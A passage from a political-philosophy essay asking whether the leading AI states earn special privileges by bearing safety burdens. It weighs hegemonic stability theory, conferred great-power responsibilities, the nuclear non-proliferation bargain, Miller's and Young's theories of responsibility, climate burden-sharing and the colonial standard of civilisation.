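The most ambitious version of the argument treats the American lead itself as the public good. The leading state decides which new systems appear first and how much testing they undergo, and others are likely to copy its safeguards. A larger lead also leaves more time for caution, since a laboratory that is a year ahead can delay a release for three months and remain in front, whereas one that is a week ahead cannot. If a less careful rival took over, it would make these decisions instead, and every country would have to live with the results. On this view, a hospital in Nairobi would benefit from the American lead even if it never used an American model.

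Bessent has come close to saying this. On 20 November 2026, after returning from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that American laboratories had to maintain their technological lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* paraphrases him as saying that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. In September he had told a congressional committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports. Chinese officials, who present their country's AI as a public good, would presumably disagree about who the good and bad guys are.

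His argument fits the security version of hegemonic stability theory better than Kindleberger's public-goods version. Webb and Krasner distinguish the two. In the public-goods version, every country gains from stability, while in the security version, states worry about who gains more. The United States can be ahead only if China is behind, so its lead cannot be a good that all countries share. Third countries might still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but defending the United States does not automatically defend Brazil, as the June order showed.

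The lead also makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for caution, and the evidence on this is mixed. Washington will sometimes do so when it sees a danger. The June order took two of the most capable American models offline for nearly three weeks, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports the complaint that this gave Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenAI also held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But in September Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. That same month Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the leader believes it must never slow down, the extra time its lead provides is of little use for safety.

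### Safety and danger from one programme

Kindleberger's stabiliser supplied something that nearly everyone wanted, but a frontier AI programme brings danger as well as protection, as the dispute over Fable 5 illustrates. By Anthropic's account, the technique that worried the government consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Defenders do this every day, but attackers could use the same list of flaws. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal way to bypass such safeguards eventually. A company that builds the best available tool for defence therefore also builds something that attackers will try to obtain.

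The invented programme can include this danger. It still costs 30 and yields 100, of which the leader captures 40. Suppose that it also creates an expected harm of 80 (the damage multiplied by its probability), with 5 falling on the leader and 75 on everyone else. The leader still comes out 5 ahead, so self-interest still leads it to pay for the programme. But the other countries gain 60 in safety and lose 75, which leaves them 15 worse off, and the world as a whole loses 10.

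A defender may object that the only alternative to the leader's programme is a rival's. If the rival would go ahead even if the leader held back, and would leave other countries 50 worse off, those countries should prefer the leader's programme, which would leave them only 15 worse off, provided that it actually prevents the rival's. This objection is serious and may be correct, but it depends on an estimate of what the rival would do. The leader makes that estimate and benefits if it is too pessimistic. The leader's own pace may also affect how fast the rival moves.

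To judge the bargain for themselves, other countries would need figures for both the danger and the protection. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, even the developer lacked these figures in June 2026, because the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

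## The case that special responsibilities must be conferred by others

Some scholars think that great powers are entitled to their privileges only if other states have assigned them the role, or at least accept it. On their view, premise 3 fails as it stands. The reasoning is much the same as for a man who washes his neighbour's windows without asking, who cannot send her a bill even if he does an excellent job. American officials describe their country's lead in AI as protection for everyone, but other countries never appointed the United States to protect them.

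*Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of this view. It starts from the problem the delegates faced at San Francisco, where states were equal in law but very unequal in strength. If every state had identical duties, no particular state would have to deal with problems that only a few can solve, but legal equality would mean very little if strength settled everything. Giving particular states extra duties, on terms the others accept, is a way to take account of both legal equality and unequal strength. States bargain over the terms and continue to argue about them afterwards. According to the chapter *Nuclear proliferation* (2012), powerful states cannot simply assert such responsibilities, which "have to be recognised as such by those to whom they are addressed".

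The book's *Introduction* (2012) begins with an attempt to reassign special responsibilities. In Beijing in November 2009, President Obama welcomed a greater role for China, in which "a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". He assumed that duties should grow with wealth. Under the book's theory, Obama could propose this change but could not bring it about just by saying so.

Acceptance by other states changes what a powerful state can do with its strength. A state with a large army and a large economy can always threaten or pay. If other states also accept its role, they will share information with it, admit its inspectors and follow its proposals without a fresh threat or payment each time. If they stop accepting that role, it keeps its army and economy, but cooperation becomes harder to get. This is roughly what the authors mean when they argue that American power depends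 on acceptance and differs from one field to another.

### Approval and leadership

The American political scientist Inis Claude had argued something similar in a 1966 article on what he called collective legitimisation. Governments take their claims to the United Nations partly to win other members' approval. Even strong governments want this approval, since power is easier to use when others think it rightful. Claude regarded approval as a political judgement, which law and morality may influence but do not settle, so a government can win it by lobbying. He later wrote about the duties of the strongest states in *The common defense and great-power responsibilities* (1986).

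Ian Clark, who co-wrote the book, applied the idea to a single dominant state in *World Order and Hegemony as an Institution of International Society* (2008). He distinguished primacy, which is a matter of resources, from hegemony, which he called "a status bestowed by others" in return for special responsibilities. (Bull, by contrast, used "hegemony" to mean occasional coercion.) Clark thought that the United States, which then accounted for about a quarter of the world's economic activity and half of its military spending, had primacy but lacked hegemony.

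Clark also adapted Bull's four conditions for acceptance. Bull wanted great powers to avoid conspicuous disorder, while Clark requires them to follow their own rules, which is harder. He thought acceptance by governments was no longer enough, because the institutions of international society now answer to a wider public.

If followers confer the role, its scope depends on who they are. Buzan (2012), in a review of Clark's *Hegemony in International Society*, reports that Clark saw the United States mainly as the leader of a coalition, with a much weaker claim to lead the world. Allies can give a state authority over their own common affairs, but not over countries outside the alliance.

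### The nuclear bargain

Bukovansky and colleagues argue that the rules on nuclear weapons did not simply reflect who had the weapons. They accept that this should be the hardest case for their theory, because few capabilities are as plain as a nuclear arsenal, so it should strongly support Waltz's view that special responsibilities go with capability.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear sites.

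The five received an exemption from that promise. The treaty does not state that they may keep their weapons forever, and it gives them duties as nuclear powers. They may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states build them. Article VI also commits each member "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Considine and Souter (2021), in *State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics*, point out that states generally treat this as a particular duty of the five, though the wording covers every member.

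States without nuclear weapons helped set the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts with no disarmament article. Mexico proposed one, and Article VI grew out of its proposal. The UN General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France was among the states that did not join at first, and New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* quotes the French complaint that the treaty was only "a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers". France and China both joined later, with the privileged status of nuclear-weapon states.

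States still disagree about their responsibilities for nuclear disarmament. In 2009, the political scientist Scott Sagan proposed that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and the states without nuclear weapons share the work. As Considine and Souter describe his plan, the five might accept inspections at a few of their sites, while the others would accept tighter limits on making nuclear fuel and help pay for verification. A reply in the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Shared Responsibilities for Nuclear Disarmament* argues that the five and their allies have more capabilities and therefore more responsibilities. It also cites a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, in which the judges found a duty to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion.

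### Complaints without a verdict

The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years, where any of them can accuse the five nuclear-weapon states of neglecting Article VI, and many do. BASIC's *Nuclear Responsibilities and the NPT* (2025), a study of the language governments used at a preparatory meeting that year, found that they still attributed special responsibilities to the five. The complaints have sometimes led to written commitments, as in 2000, when the five agreed to an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

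The conferences are much worse at reaching a judgement. A final document needs unanimous approval, and members last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). A state can therefore block criticism of itself, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports Russia did in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. In May 2026 the conference failed for the third time in a row, while the United States and Iran quarrelled over Iran's nuclear programme and the American attacks on it. It failed even though negotiators had already made several deletions, according to Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They had dropped a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals,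 which had expired in February.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three deadlocks to a single regional issue, so they should not be read as evidence that other states have lost confidence in the five nuclear-weapon states. But any of the five can block a review, which makes it a weak way to hold them to their side of the bargain.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is better evidence of withdrawn acceptance. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. It forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and makes no exception for the five. Considine and Souter explain that its supporters want to discredit the idea of a responsible nuclear-armed state. They also cite William Walker, a scholar who had tried to spell out what responsible possession would involve. He feared that states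 could use good behaviour as an excuse for not disarming, much as alcoholics resist demands to give up drinking by showing that they have it under control.

The United States, Britain and France boycotted the negotiations. Like the ban's supporters, they claimed to be the responsible side, appealing afterwards to a "common responsibility to protect and strengthen our collective security system", which they said the ban would undermine.

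The ban treaty had 73 members in early 2025 and 75 when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). That is well short of the 122 states that voted for it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, presided over the conference. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the argument that international tension justifies delay, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

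These states have withdrawn only part of their acceptance. VNA's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants affirmed that the ban complements the older treaty. They are keeping their own promise not to acquire the bomb but refuse to regard the five as entitled to it. Allies that rely on American nuclear protection have mostly stayed outside the ban. Acceptance is now divided, and the five have lost some of it but have not given up any warheads as a result.

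### When the holder lets the role go

The American role in global finance ended differently. At Bretton Woods in 1944, 44 countries agreed to tie their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The agreement made the dollar the currency everyone needed to hold and gave the United States a duty to keep it sound. In 1971 the United States unilaterally ended the exchange. Its economic weight has since declined, and markets, private firms and informal networks have taken over much of the work of managing global finance. According to the summary in Walt's (2013) review of *Special Responsibilities*, it is no longer clear that any single actor is responsible for it.

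### Does recognition just follow power?

Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, admires the book but thinks its cases support realism more than it acknowledges. The United States and Russia may have cut their arsenals because they accepted a duty under the treaty, but they may equally have wanted to save money and steady their relations, and both are still modernising the weapons they kept. Walt considers material capability the most important factor in whether a state can even contemplate a special role. He also complains that the book offers no theory of its own and so cannot identify when such roles work. He concludes that states cooperate most readily when the strongest think it serves their own narrow interests.

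India strengthens his case. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late for the treaty to recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state, and it never signed the treaty. President Bush nevertheless declared it a responsible nuclear state in 2005, and three years later the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with it. India had grown stronger, and the United States wanted it as a partner. A realist would add that the treaty had recognised exactly the five states that already had the bomb.

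The best reply is that recognition follows power only loosely. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five as nuclear-weapon states. Those five have also made concessions to win other states' acceptance, which suggests that they value it. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 they needed the other members' agreement to extend it. They got an indefinite extension, but only alongside new commitments on disarmament and a stronger review process.

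Walt seems to be right about which states get considered for a special role, but the conferral theory better explains the terms on which they hold it and why they work so hard to defend their record. The dispute matters less to a defender of the leading AI states than it may appear, because the defender's argument would fail even if the realists were right. If recognition only ever follows power, then states get privileges because they are strong, which conflicts with premise 3's claim that privileges come from bearing burdens.

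### Four tests for a conferred role

These cases suggest some ways to tell a conferred role from one a state has assigned itself. One should ask who agreed, and especially whether the states that bear the costs did, since those that benefit from a privilege will naturally approve of it. The agreement should name duties, because otherwise the holder can decide later what it promised. Somebody other than the holder must be able to complain. Finally, those who gave the role should be able to take it back, because otherwise their acceptance will bind people who would later refuse it.

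| Test | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bretton Woods | India's nuclear standing after 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed? | Nearly all states, including those that gave up the bomb | 44 countries | The United States, then the main nuclear exporters |
| Which duties did they name? | Not to spread nuclear weapons, and to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline | To exchange official dollars for gold at a fixed price | To separate civil from military sites and open the civil ones to inspection |
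| Who can complain? | Any member, though one objection blocks a joint verdict | Governments with dollars, which could demand gold | The exporters, which can stop sales |
| Can they take the role back? | Only with the consent of all five, since each can block an amendment | Not by a vote, though they could abandon the dollar | They can end the trade, but India keeps its weapons |

None of the three passes every test comfortably. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does very well on agreement but badly on withdrawal. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but leaving doesn't change the status of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. In 1995 the other members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and so gave up the chance to let it lapse, which was probably their best means of enforcing the disarmament obligation in Article VI.

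### What other states have conferred in AI

No treaty gives the United States or China a special role in AI. The closest thing is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including both of them, and the European Union agreed to at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to those who develop the most powerful systems. That duty falls on developers, which are mostly companies, and it comes with no privilege. Most of the world's states were not among the signatories, and the declaration set up no procedure for complaints.

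Both governments have also won support at the United Nations, where the General Assembly in 2024 adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, each without a vote. States that back a proposal follow its sponsor on that occasion without appointing it to manage anything, and neither resolution exempts its sponsor from rules that apply to others.

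The direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, which Bessent described in November 2026, is an agreement between only the two leading states. Each has in effect recognised the other as the counterpart that matters. Other countries that an accident in either state might harm were not parties to the agreement, so on the first test it confers no special responsibilities on their behalf.

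Other countries are a little better able to complain. In 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where any member can raise its concerns, though the Dialogue has no power to judge anyone's conduct. Even a close ally may not get what it asks for. In June 2026 Washington turned down Britain's request for an exemption, although Britain had helped to test Fable 5. Other countries also cannot withdraw the role, because they never conferred it. They could buy fewer American or Chinese systems, which would hurt the companies but would not stop either state from developing more.

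In Clark's terms, then, the United States and China have primacy in AI but not hegemony. A defender could answer that other countries have accepted their lead through their conduct, since they buy the models, copy the safety standards and seldom try to stop the research. But a hospital that buys an American model has not agreed to let the US government decide how much danger the next model should pose to it, just as an airline passenger has not agreed to exempt the aircraft maker from safety rules.

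A more serious answer is that conferral takes too long. In 1958 Ireland began pressing for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and states could not sign one until 1968. Frontier AI may change drastically in far less time. Clark argued that the world could not wait for a more appealing distribution of power before dealing with shared problems. He concluded that the United States and other countries should start building an accepted role at once, but not that the United States could act as though it already had one.

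If other states conferred such a role on terms like those of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two leading states might continue work that everyone else had renounced, but they would owe the others sincere efforts to end the danger. Those terms would not permit them to impose whatever risks they think worthwhile.

A state can, however, have duties without being appointed to them. In Prague in 2009, Obama said that the United States had a moral responsibility to act on disarmament, as the only country to have used a nuclear weapon. That responsibility rested on what the country had done, so nobody needed to confer it.

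## The case for assigning duties by causation, capacity and benefit

Obama based his claim about disarmament on past conduct. A state may also owe more than others because it is better able to help, or because it gained from whatever caused the problem. Philosophers who assign duties on these grounds treat the extra burdens in premise 2 of the five-step argument as something like debts.

### Miller's six connections

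David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, developed the best-known theory of this kind. He starts from people in serious need and argues that it is morally unacceptable to leave them there. Somebody must therefore have a remedial responsibility, meaning a duty to prevent or repair the harm. If the duty falls on humanity in general, each country can leave the work to the others, so Miller looks for connections that pick out particular nations. He lists six:

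- Causal responsibility: the nation's actions played some part in bringing the harm about.
- Outcome responsibility: the harm resulted from what the nation itself chose to do, whether or not it deserves blame.
- Moral responsibility: the nation is to blame, because it knew or should have known what would happen.
- Capacity: the nation is able to help.
- Benefit: the nation gained from what caused the harm.
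- Community: the nation has special ties to the people who need help.

The first three are easy to confuse. If someone shoves a man into a vase and it breaks, the man helps to cause the breakage but has no outcome responsibility for it. If he breaks the vase by tripping over his own feet, he has outcome responsibility and should probably pay for it. If he throws the vase at the wall, he is also to blame.

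Different connections can make different nations responsible, and Miller offers no formula for weighing the connections against each other. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes his admission that "there is no algorithm" and that people must rely on their intuitions. This is a drawback in international politics, where governments' intuitions tend to favour their own financial interests. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, also objects that a state which caused the suffering might escape the duty to relieve it, for example because a richer neighbour is better placed to help. Miller could answer that the neighbour should help now and recover the cost from the state that caused the suffering, but Brooks points out that no international body can make either state pay.

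Brooks also doubts that nations are the only groups that can hold such duties. He argues that members of a church or profession can share the kind of identity Miller relies on. Applied to AI, his argument would extend the duties to researchers, and perhaps to the companies that employ them.

### What each ground gets right and wrong

Causation is the basis for assigning duties that most people think of first, and environmental lawyers know it as the "polluter pays" principle. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, offers two arguments for it. The principle discourages pollution, and it treats people as agents who are responsible for their effects on the world, good and bad.

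The standard counterexample is a polluter who could not have known better, such as a factory owner who pours waste into a river when every chemist believes it is harmless. Miller thinks the owner should usually still repair the damage, although nobody can fairly blame him. But Miller doubts that the same reasoning covers early greenhouse gas emissions. He estimates that everything emitted before about 1985, when the danger became common knowledge, would have warmed the planet by no more than 1°C in the long run. Most of the harm comes from later emissions.

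Joseph Chan, who commented on the lectures, replied with a story about two groups that share a fallen tree trunk as a bridge. One group has crossed it constantly to trade, while the other has used it only in medical emergencies. When the second group also starts to trade, the trunk turns out to be too weak and they need a new bridge. Chan thought the first group should pay most of the cost. Miller answered that this is right only if each early crossing weakened the trunk. If the trunk would have lasted indefinitely under the old pattern of use, the groups should split the cost, perhaps according to how much each will gain from the new bridge.

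This disagreement matters less for AI than for the climate. Early language models probably did little lasting damage, so counting or excluding them makes little difference to each state's duties. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for recent work, because the United States and China both acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable systems might cause catastrophic harm. Miller holds that once states have recognised the need for an agreement to control a damaging activity, carrying on regardless is itself a form of harm. The declaration falls a little short of his test, because it called for cooperation but did not say that anyone must stop.

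Capacity has a simpler justification. When a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the bank should go in, and the question of fault can wait. Suppose, though, that a man on the bank pushed the child in and is now watching. The swimmer must still go in, but if capacity were the only ground for assigning duties, she would also have to pay for her ruined clothes, and the man would owe nothing. Capacity is therefore a good guide to who should act in an emergency and a worse one to who should bear the final cost.

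Assigning duties by benefit is useful when the people who did the damage have died. Miller imagines someone who keeps a painting that his grandfather stole. The grandson perpetuates the injustice by failing to return it. More generally, Miller argues that people who claim the inherited advantages of living in a rich country should accept the burdens that came with them.

But people can also benefit from a harm without seeking it or taking part in it. Suppose a badly built bridge collapses and a ferry operator's trade doubles. It is hard to see why he owes the injured more than any other local business does. A company that earns money by building risky AI systems differs from him because its gain comes from the risky activity itself. A patient in Kenya whose doctor uses one of those systems is much more like the ferry operator.

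### Young's social connection model

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that theories that look for the responsible party miss something when millions of people contribute to an injustice. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney contracted with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A garment might pass through an importer, an exporter, a contractor and several small factories, and the women who sewed it often received less than 6 per cent of its price.

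A factory manager who has workers beaten is guilty, and Young wanted courts to deal with him under what she called the liability model. But punishing him leaves in place the system that rewards low costs. She therefore added a social connection model, under which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, including retailers and shoppers who are not to blame.

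Her model differs from the liability model in five ways. Finding one party guilty does not clear the others. Conditions that everyone treats as normal, such as fierce price competition, are also open to question. Responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and it is shared, so nobody can calculate an exact portion. People can discharge it only by acting together. Even the victims share the responsibility, since the workers know the factories best and have the strongest interest in reform.

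The forward-looking emphasis suits AI, because nobody can be liable for a disaster that has not happened. Young's treatment of competition is even more useful. Her factory owners say they can't afford better ventilation because a rival would undercut them. She accepts that this is often true, but takes it as a reason for common standards that would protect decent employers from careless ones. Bessent makes the same kind of argument when he says America cannot pause because China won't. On Young's view, even if he is right, the competitive pressure gives Washington and Beijing a duty to work together to reduce it.

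The model is much weaker on how much each party owes. Young said that the power to influence a process affects the degree of responsibility, but in 2005 she left the details for later. The fuller version of *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2006) added privilege, interest and the ability to act collectively. Power and privilege closely resemble Miller's capacity and benefit, so anyone dividing up duties will use much the same grounds under either theory. Young's lasting disagreement with Miller is that she would say a state that has done its share still has work to do if the dangerous race continues.

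### Thirty years of climate negotiations

Governments have argued about these grounds in climate negotiations since 1992. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that year, they adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every state must act on environmental problems but some are expected to do more than others. The Rio Declaration justifies the greater demands on developed countries by both causation (the pressure their societies put on the environment) and capacity (the money and technology they command).

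The United States accepted only one of these reasons, capacity. In a formal statement, it agreed that developed countries had a special leadership role because of their industrial experience, wealth and expertise. But it rejected any reading of the principle that implied legal liability or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. Five months before governments adopted it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty unless it also bound developing countries in the same period. The senators also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate for approval, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

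The American objection was plainly self-interested, but it had some merit. According to Buzan and Falkner (2023), in *La responsabilidad ambiental de las grandes potencias internacionales*, American governments were the first to argue that the division of the burden should give more weight to emerging economies' future emissions. China has been the largest emitter since 2006. Miller, who did not want to excuse rich countries, also thought that China and India could cause a disaster by themselves if they developed as the West had.

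The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the principle but let each country choose its own target. Rich countries still had to help pay for poorer ones, a duty based on capacity. But governments greatly weakened causation as a basis for duties, because the decision that accompanied the agreement stated that the agreement's article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation. Even with these weaker terms, President Trump has withdrawn the United States from the agreement twice.

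Buzan and Falkner distinguish negative environmental power, the ability to damage the environment, from positive power, the ability to protect it or promote cooperation. Both are concentrated in a few countries. The ten largest emitters, for example, produce two thirds of all greenhouse gases. But the special duties fell on industrialised countries as a class, not on the great powers. China could therefore present itself as a responsible great power while claiming the lighter duties of a developing country. Buzan and Falkner judge China only partly responsible, and find that none of the major environmental powers has led consistently.

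They also note that the European Union has lost influence in climate negotiations by cutting its emissions, because other states have less to fear from it. Similarly, a state that closed its most dangerous AI laboratories might have less to offer in a bargain over safety, while one that kept them open could demand concessions in return for closing them.

### Dividing a fund of 100

Officials and scholars have begun to assign AI duties informally. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, Fu (2019), a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, observes that the United States leads in AI and China follows. She concludes that the two "should shoulder greater responsibility" for thinking ahead. She does not say how much greater, or how the two should divide it.

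Suppose governments set up a fund of 100 to prevent AI incidents by paying for testing, warning systems and emergency teams. The table divides the cost under each ground. The capacity figures use rough shares of world output in 2025 at market exchange rates. Public data on computing power and AI earnings by country are patchy, so the figures for causation and benefit are invented, on the assumption that the United States is well ahead.

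| Ground | Basis for the shares | United States | China | Other rich states | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Computing power for frontier AI, by the company's home country (invented) | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Capacity | National income (approximate) | 26 | 17 | 34 | 23 |
| Capacity, sparing the poor | Income above $3,000 a person (approximate) | 32 | 16 | 41 | 11 |
| Benefit to developers | AI companies' revenue, by home country (invented) | 75 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
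| Benefit to developers and users | Revenue plus users' gains (invented) | 45 | 18 | 25 | 12 |

The third row exempts the first $3,000 for each person, because a simple share of income is hard on poor countries. The last group has about 5.7 billion people and an output of roughly $27 trillion, so the exemption removes $17 trillion of that and cuts the group's share by more than half. Miller proposed a similar principle for the climate, called equal sacrifice, which exempts societies where poverty is endemic and has the others bear the same cost per person, measured in lost economic growth.

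Depending on the ground chosen, the American share ranges from 26 to 75 percent, and the share of the other rich states from 8 to 41 percent. These other states include Japan and Germany, which have little frontier AI. The choice of ground matters less for climate duties, because many countries grew rich by burning fossil fuels. In a thesis on climate burdens, McLaughlin argues that ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility. In AI it would be a poor substitute, because it would place heavy duties on many countries that did little to create the danger.

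The causation row also depends on what is counted. Computing power measures activity, which is an imperfect guide to danger because a small, careless laboratory may create more of it than a large, careful one. Chinese companies rent some of their computing power abroad, so counting it by location would move part of China's bill to the countries that host the data centres. If the fund also charged suppliers, the Netherlands would owe something for its chip-making machines, much as Young's retailers share responsibility for the factories.

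Negotiators might compromise by averaging causation, the version of capacity that spares the poor, and the broader measure of benefit. The United States would then pay 49 percent, China 18 percent, the other rich states 25 percent and the rest 8 percent. Counting causation twice would raise the American share to 54 percent. No theory determines the weights, but on every ground in the table the United States owes more than any other single state, and China owes the second most.

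The leading states also owe more than money. Norway can pay for a test of an American system, but it cannot order the developer to delay the release. Even if someone else paid the whole 100, the two governments with authority over the main laboratories would still have to use that authority.

### Does paying more earn a larger say?

A duty based on causation, capacity or benefit gives whoever bears it no rights in return. A motorist who pays for a car he has dented gains no right to dent another one. Similarly, a leading AI state can have far greater duties than Brazil or Kenya does and still have no right to endanger them.

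If paying one's share earned privileges, countries could perversely gain more of them by putting more people in danger. In the causation row, the United States accounts for 70 units of risky activity and everyone else for 30. If it doubled its activity to 140 units while everyone else's stayed the same, its share of the bill would rise from 70 to about 82 percent, and it would earn extra privileges as a result.

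A defender may reply that those who bear the burden should at least have more say in what happens. Buzan and Falkner make a similar case on practical grounds, observing that the climate regime is unattractive to great powers because it gives them responsibilities and almost no rights. They suggest a small forum of six great environmental powers or ten major emitters, perhaps with rotating extra members. They also concede that such a club would have trouble winning acceptance, because developing countries have consistently resisted similar moves. Falkner told LSE that there was anxiety when great powers seemed to be negotiating among themselves before asking everyone else to ratify the result.

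Their proposal may well be sensible, but it is an argument about incentives. A seat in the club could be necessary to get a powerful state to take part, as the veto was at San Francisco. But demanding a seat in return for fulfilling existing duties does not show that the state deserves one.

Fairness does allow contributors to ask to see the accounts and to help choose how the fund spends their money. A state that pays more than it owes has a somewhat better case for extra influence. If the American share is 49 and the United States pays 60, the extra 11 contributes to other people's safety. By the same reasoning, though, the other rich states would have an even stronger claim under the capacity principle, because they would be paying 41 largely to contain dangers that American and Chinese companies had created.

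Poor countries also have a claim to be heard that does not depend on paying, because an AI-assisted epidemic would be no less deadly in a country that had contributed only 2 to the fund. Miller argues that giving some citizens more votes than others, even because of their expertise, would treat those with fewer as less than full members of society. He was writing about people in one country, and equal votes for states of very different sizes are harder to defend.

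A defender could still point out that precautions sometimes make it permissible to impose a risk. A driver with good brakes and insurance may use the road, even though he puts pedestrians in slight danger. Perhaps a state that pays for prevention and promises compensation may likewise develop some AI systems that would otherwise be impermissible. But if those precautions justify the risk, they justify it for any state that takes them, whether or not it is a great power.

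## The postcolonial case against great-power responsibility

Governments assigned international duties by capacity long before they negotiated over the climate. In 1919 the victors of the First World War had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the League of Nations' Covenant entrusted the responsibility of ruling the people who lived there to "advanced nations" suited to it by their resources, experience or geographical position.

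Postcolonial critics, who study how colonial rule shaped the present world, see this as a typical use of the language of responsibility. They argue that strong states have repeatedly claimed a right to rule weaker ones by describing their greater power as a burden. If one people must look after another, it seems to follow that it may also give orders and decide when the other is ready to manage alone. The critics therefore object to premise 3 of the five-step argument, which derives privileges from burdens, and to the order that premise 1 takes for granted.

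### The standard of civilisation

In the nineteenth century, European states admitted other countries to full membership of international society only if they met what lawyers called the standard of civilisation. Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984) reconstructs it as five requirements. A state had to protect basic rights, especially those of foreigners. It had to have a working administration that could organise its defence, follow international law and run proper courts, and keep permanent diplomatic channels open. It also had to conform to the accepted practices of civilised society, which ruled out slavery and polygamy. Gong pointed out that the reasoning was circular, since Europeans drew the standard from their own norms and then found that other countries fell short of it.

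Some of the requirements were sensible, but the states that judged whether a country met them also profited when it failed. China signed the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 under threat of bombardment. That treaty and the agreements that followed fixed China's tariffs at a low rate and exempted British subjects from Chinese jurisdiction. European governments justified such arrangements by the poor state of local justice, and they decided when local justice had improved enough for the arrangements to end.

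Keene's *Beyond the Anarchical Society* argues that the order Europeans kept overseas had a different purpose from the one Bull described. Europeans aimed at toleration among themselves, so that states with different customs could live together in peace, but elsewhere they aimed to spread civilisation and divided up sovereignty to do it. A British diplomat would never have claimed a share in governing France, but a British colonial official would readily take over an Indian prince's powers, even ones guaranteed by treaty, if he thought progress required it.

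Anderson, in *The Standard of Civilization*, finds an older justification for intervention in the work of Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch lawyer often treated as a founder of the idea of international society. Grotius held that kings may punish grave violations of natural law anywhere, even when the violations did not harm them or their subjects. A powerful ruler could therefore appoint himself to enforce that law abroad.

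The standard was also vague. Lai's *Sovereignty and “Civilization”* describes it as window dressing for power politics and shows that Japan exploited the vagueness in its struggle for full membership. Japan had itself suffered under unequal treaties, but it later used the language of civilisation against its neighbours and annexed Korea in 1910.

### A sacred trust

The League's mandate system was meant to be better than this. Some of the victors wanted to annex the captured territories, but President Wilson opposed them. Anghie (2016) describes the compromise in *International Institutions and the Colonial Origins of Law and Development*. The Covenant called the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization", and the governing state, known as the mandatory, held its territory on the League's behalf. The League divided the territories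 into three classes. Class A covered former Ottoman territories such as Iraq, which the League provisionally recognised as independent nations. Class B included German territories in Central Africa. Class C covered South West Africa and the Pacific islands, where the mandatory could apply its own laws as if the territory were part of its own.

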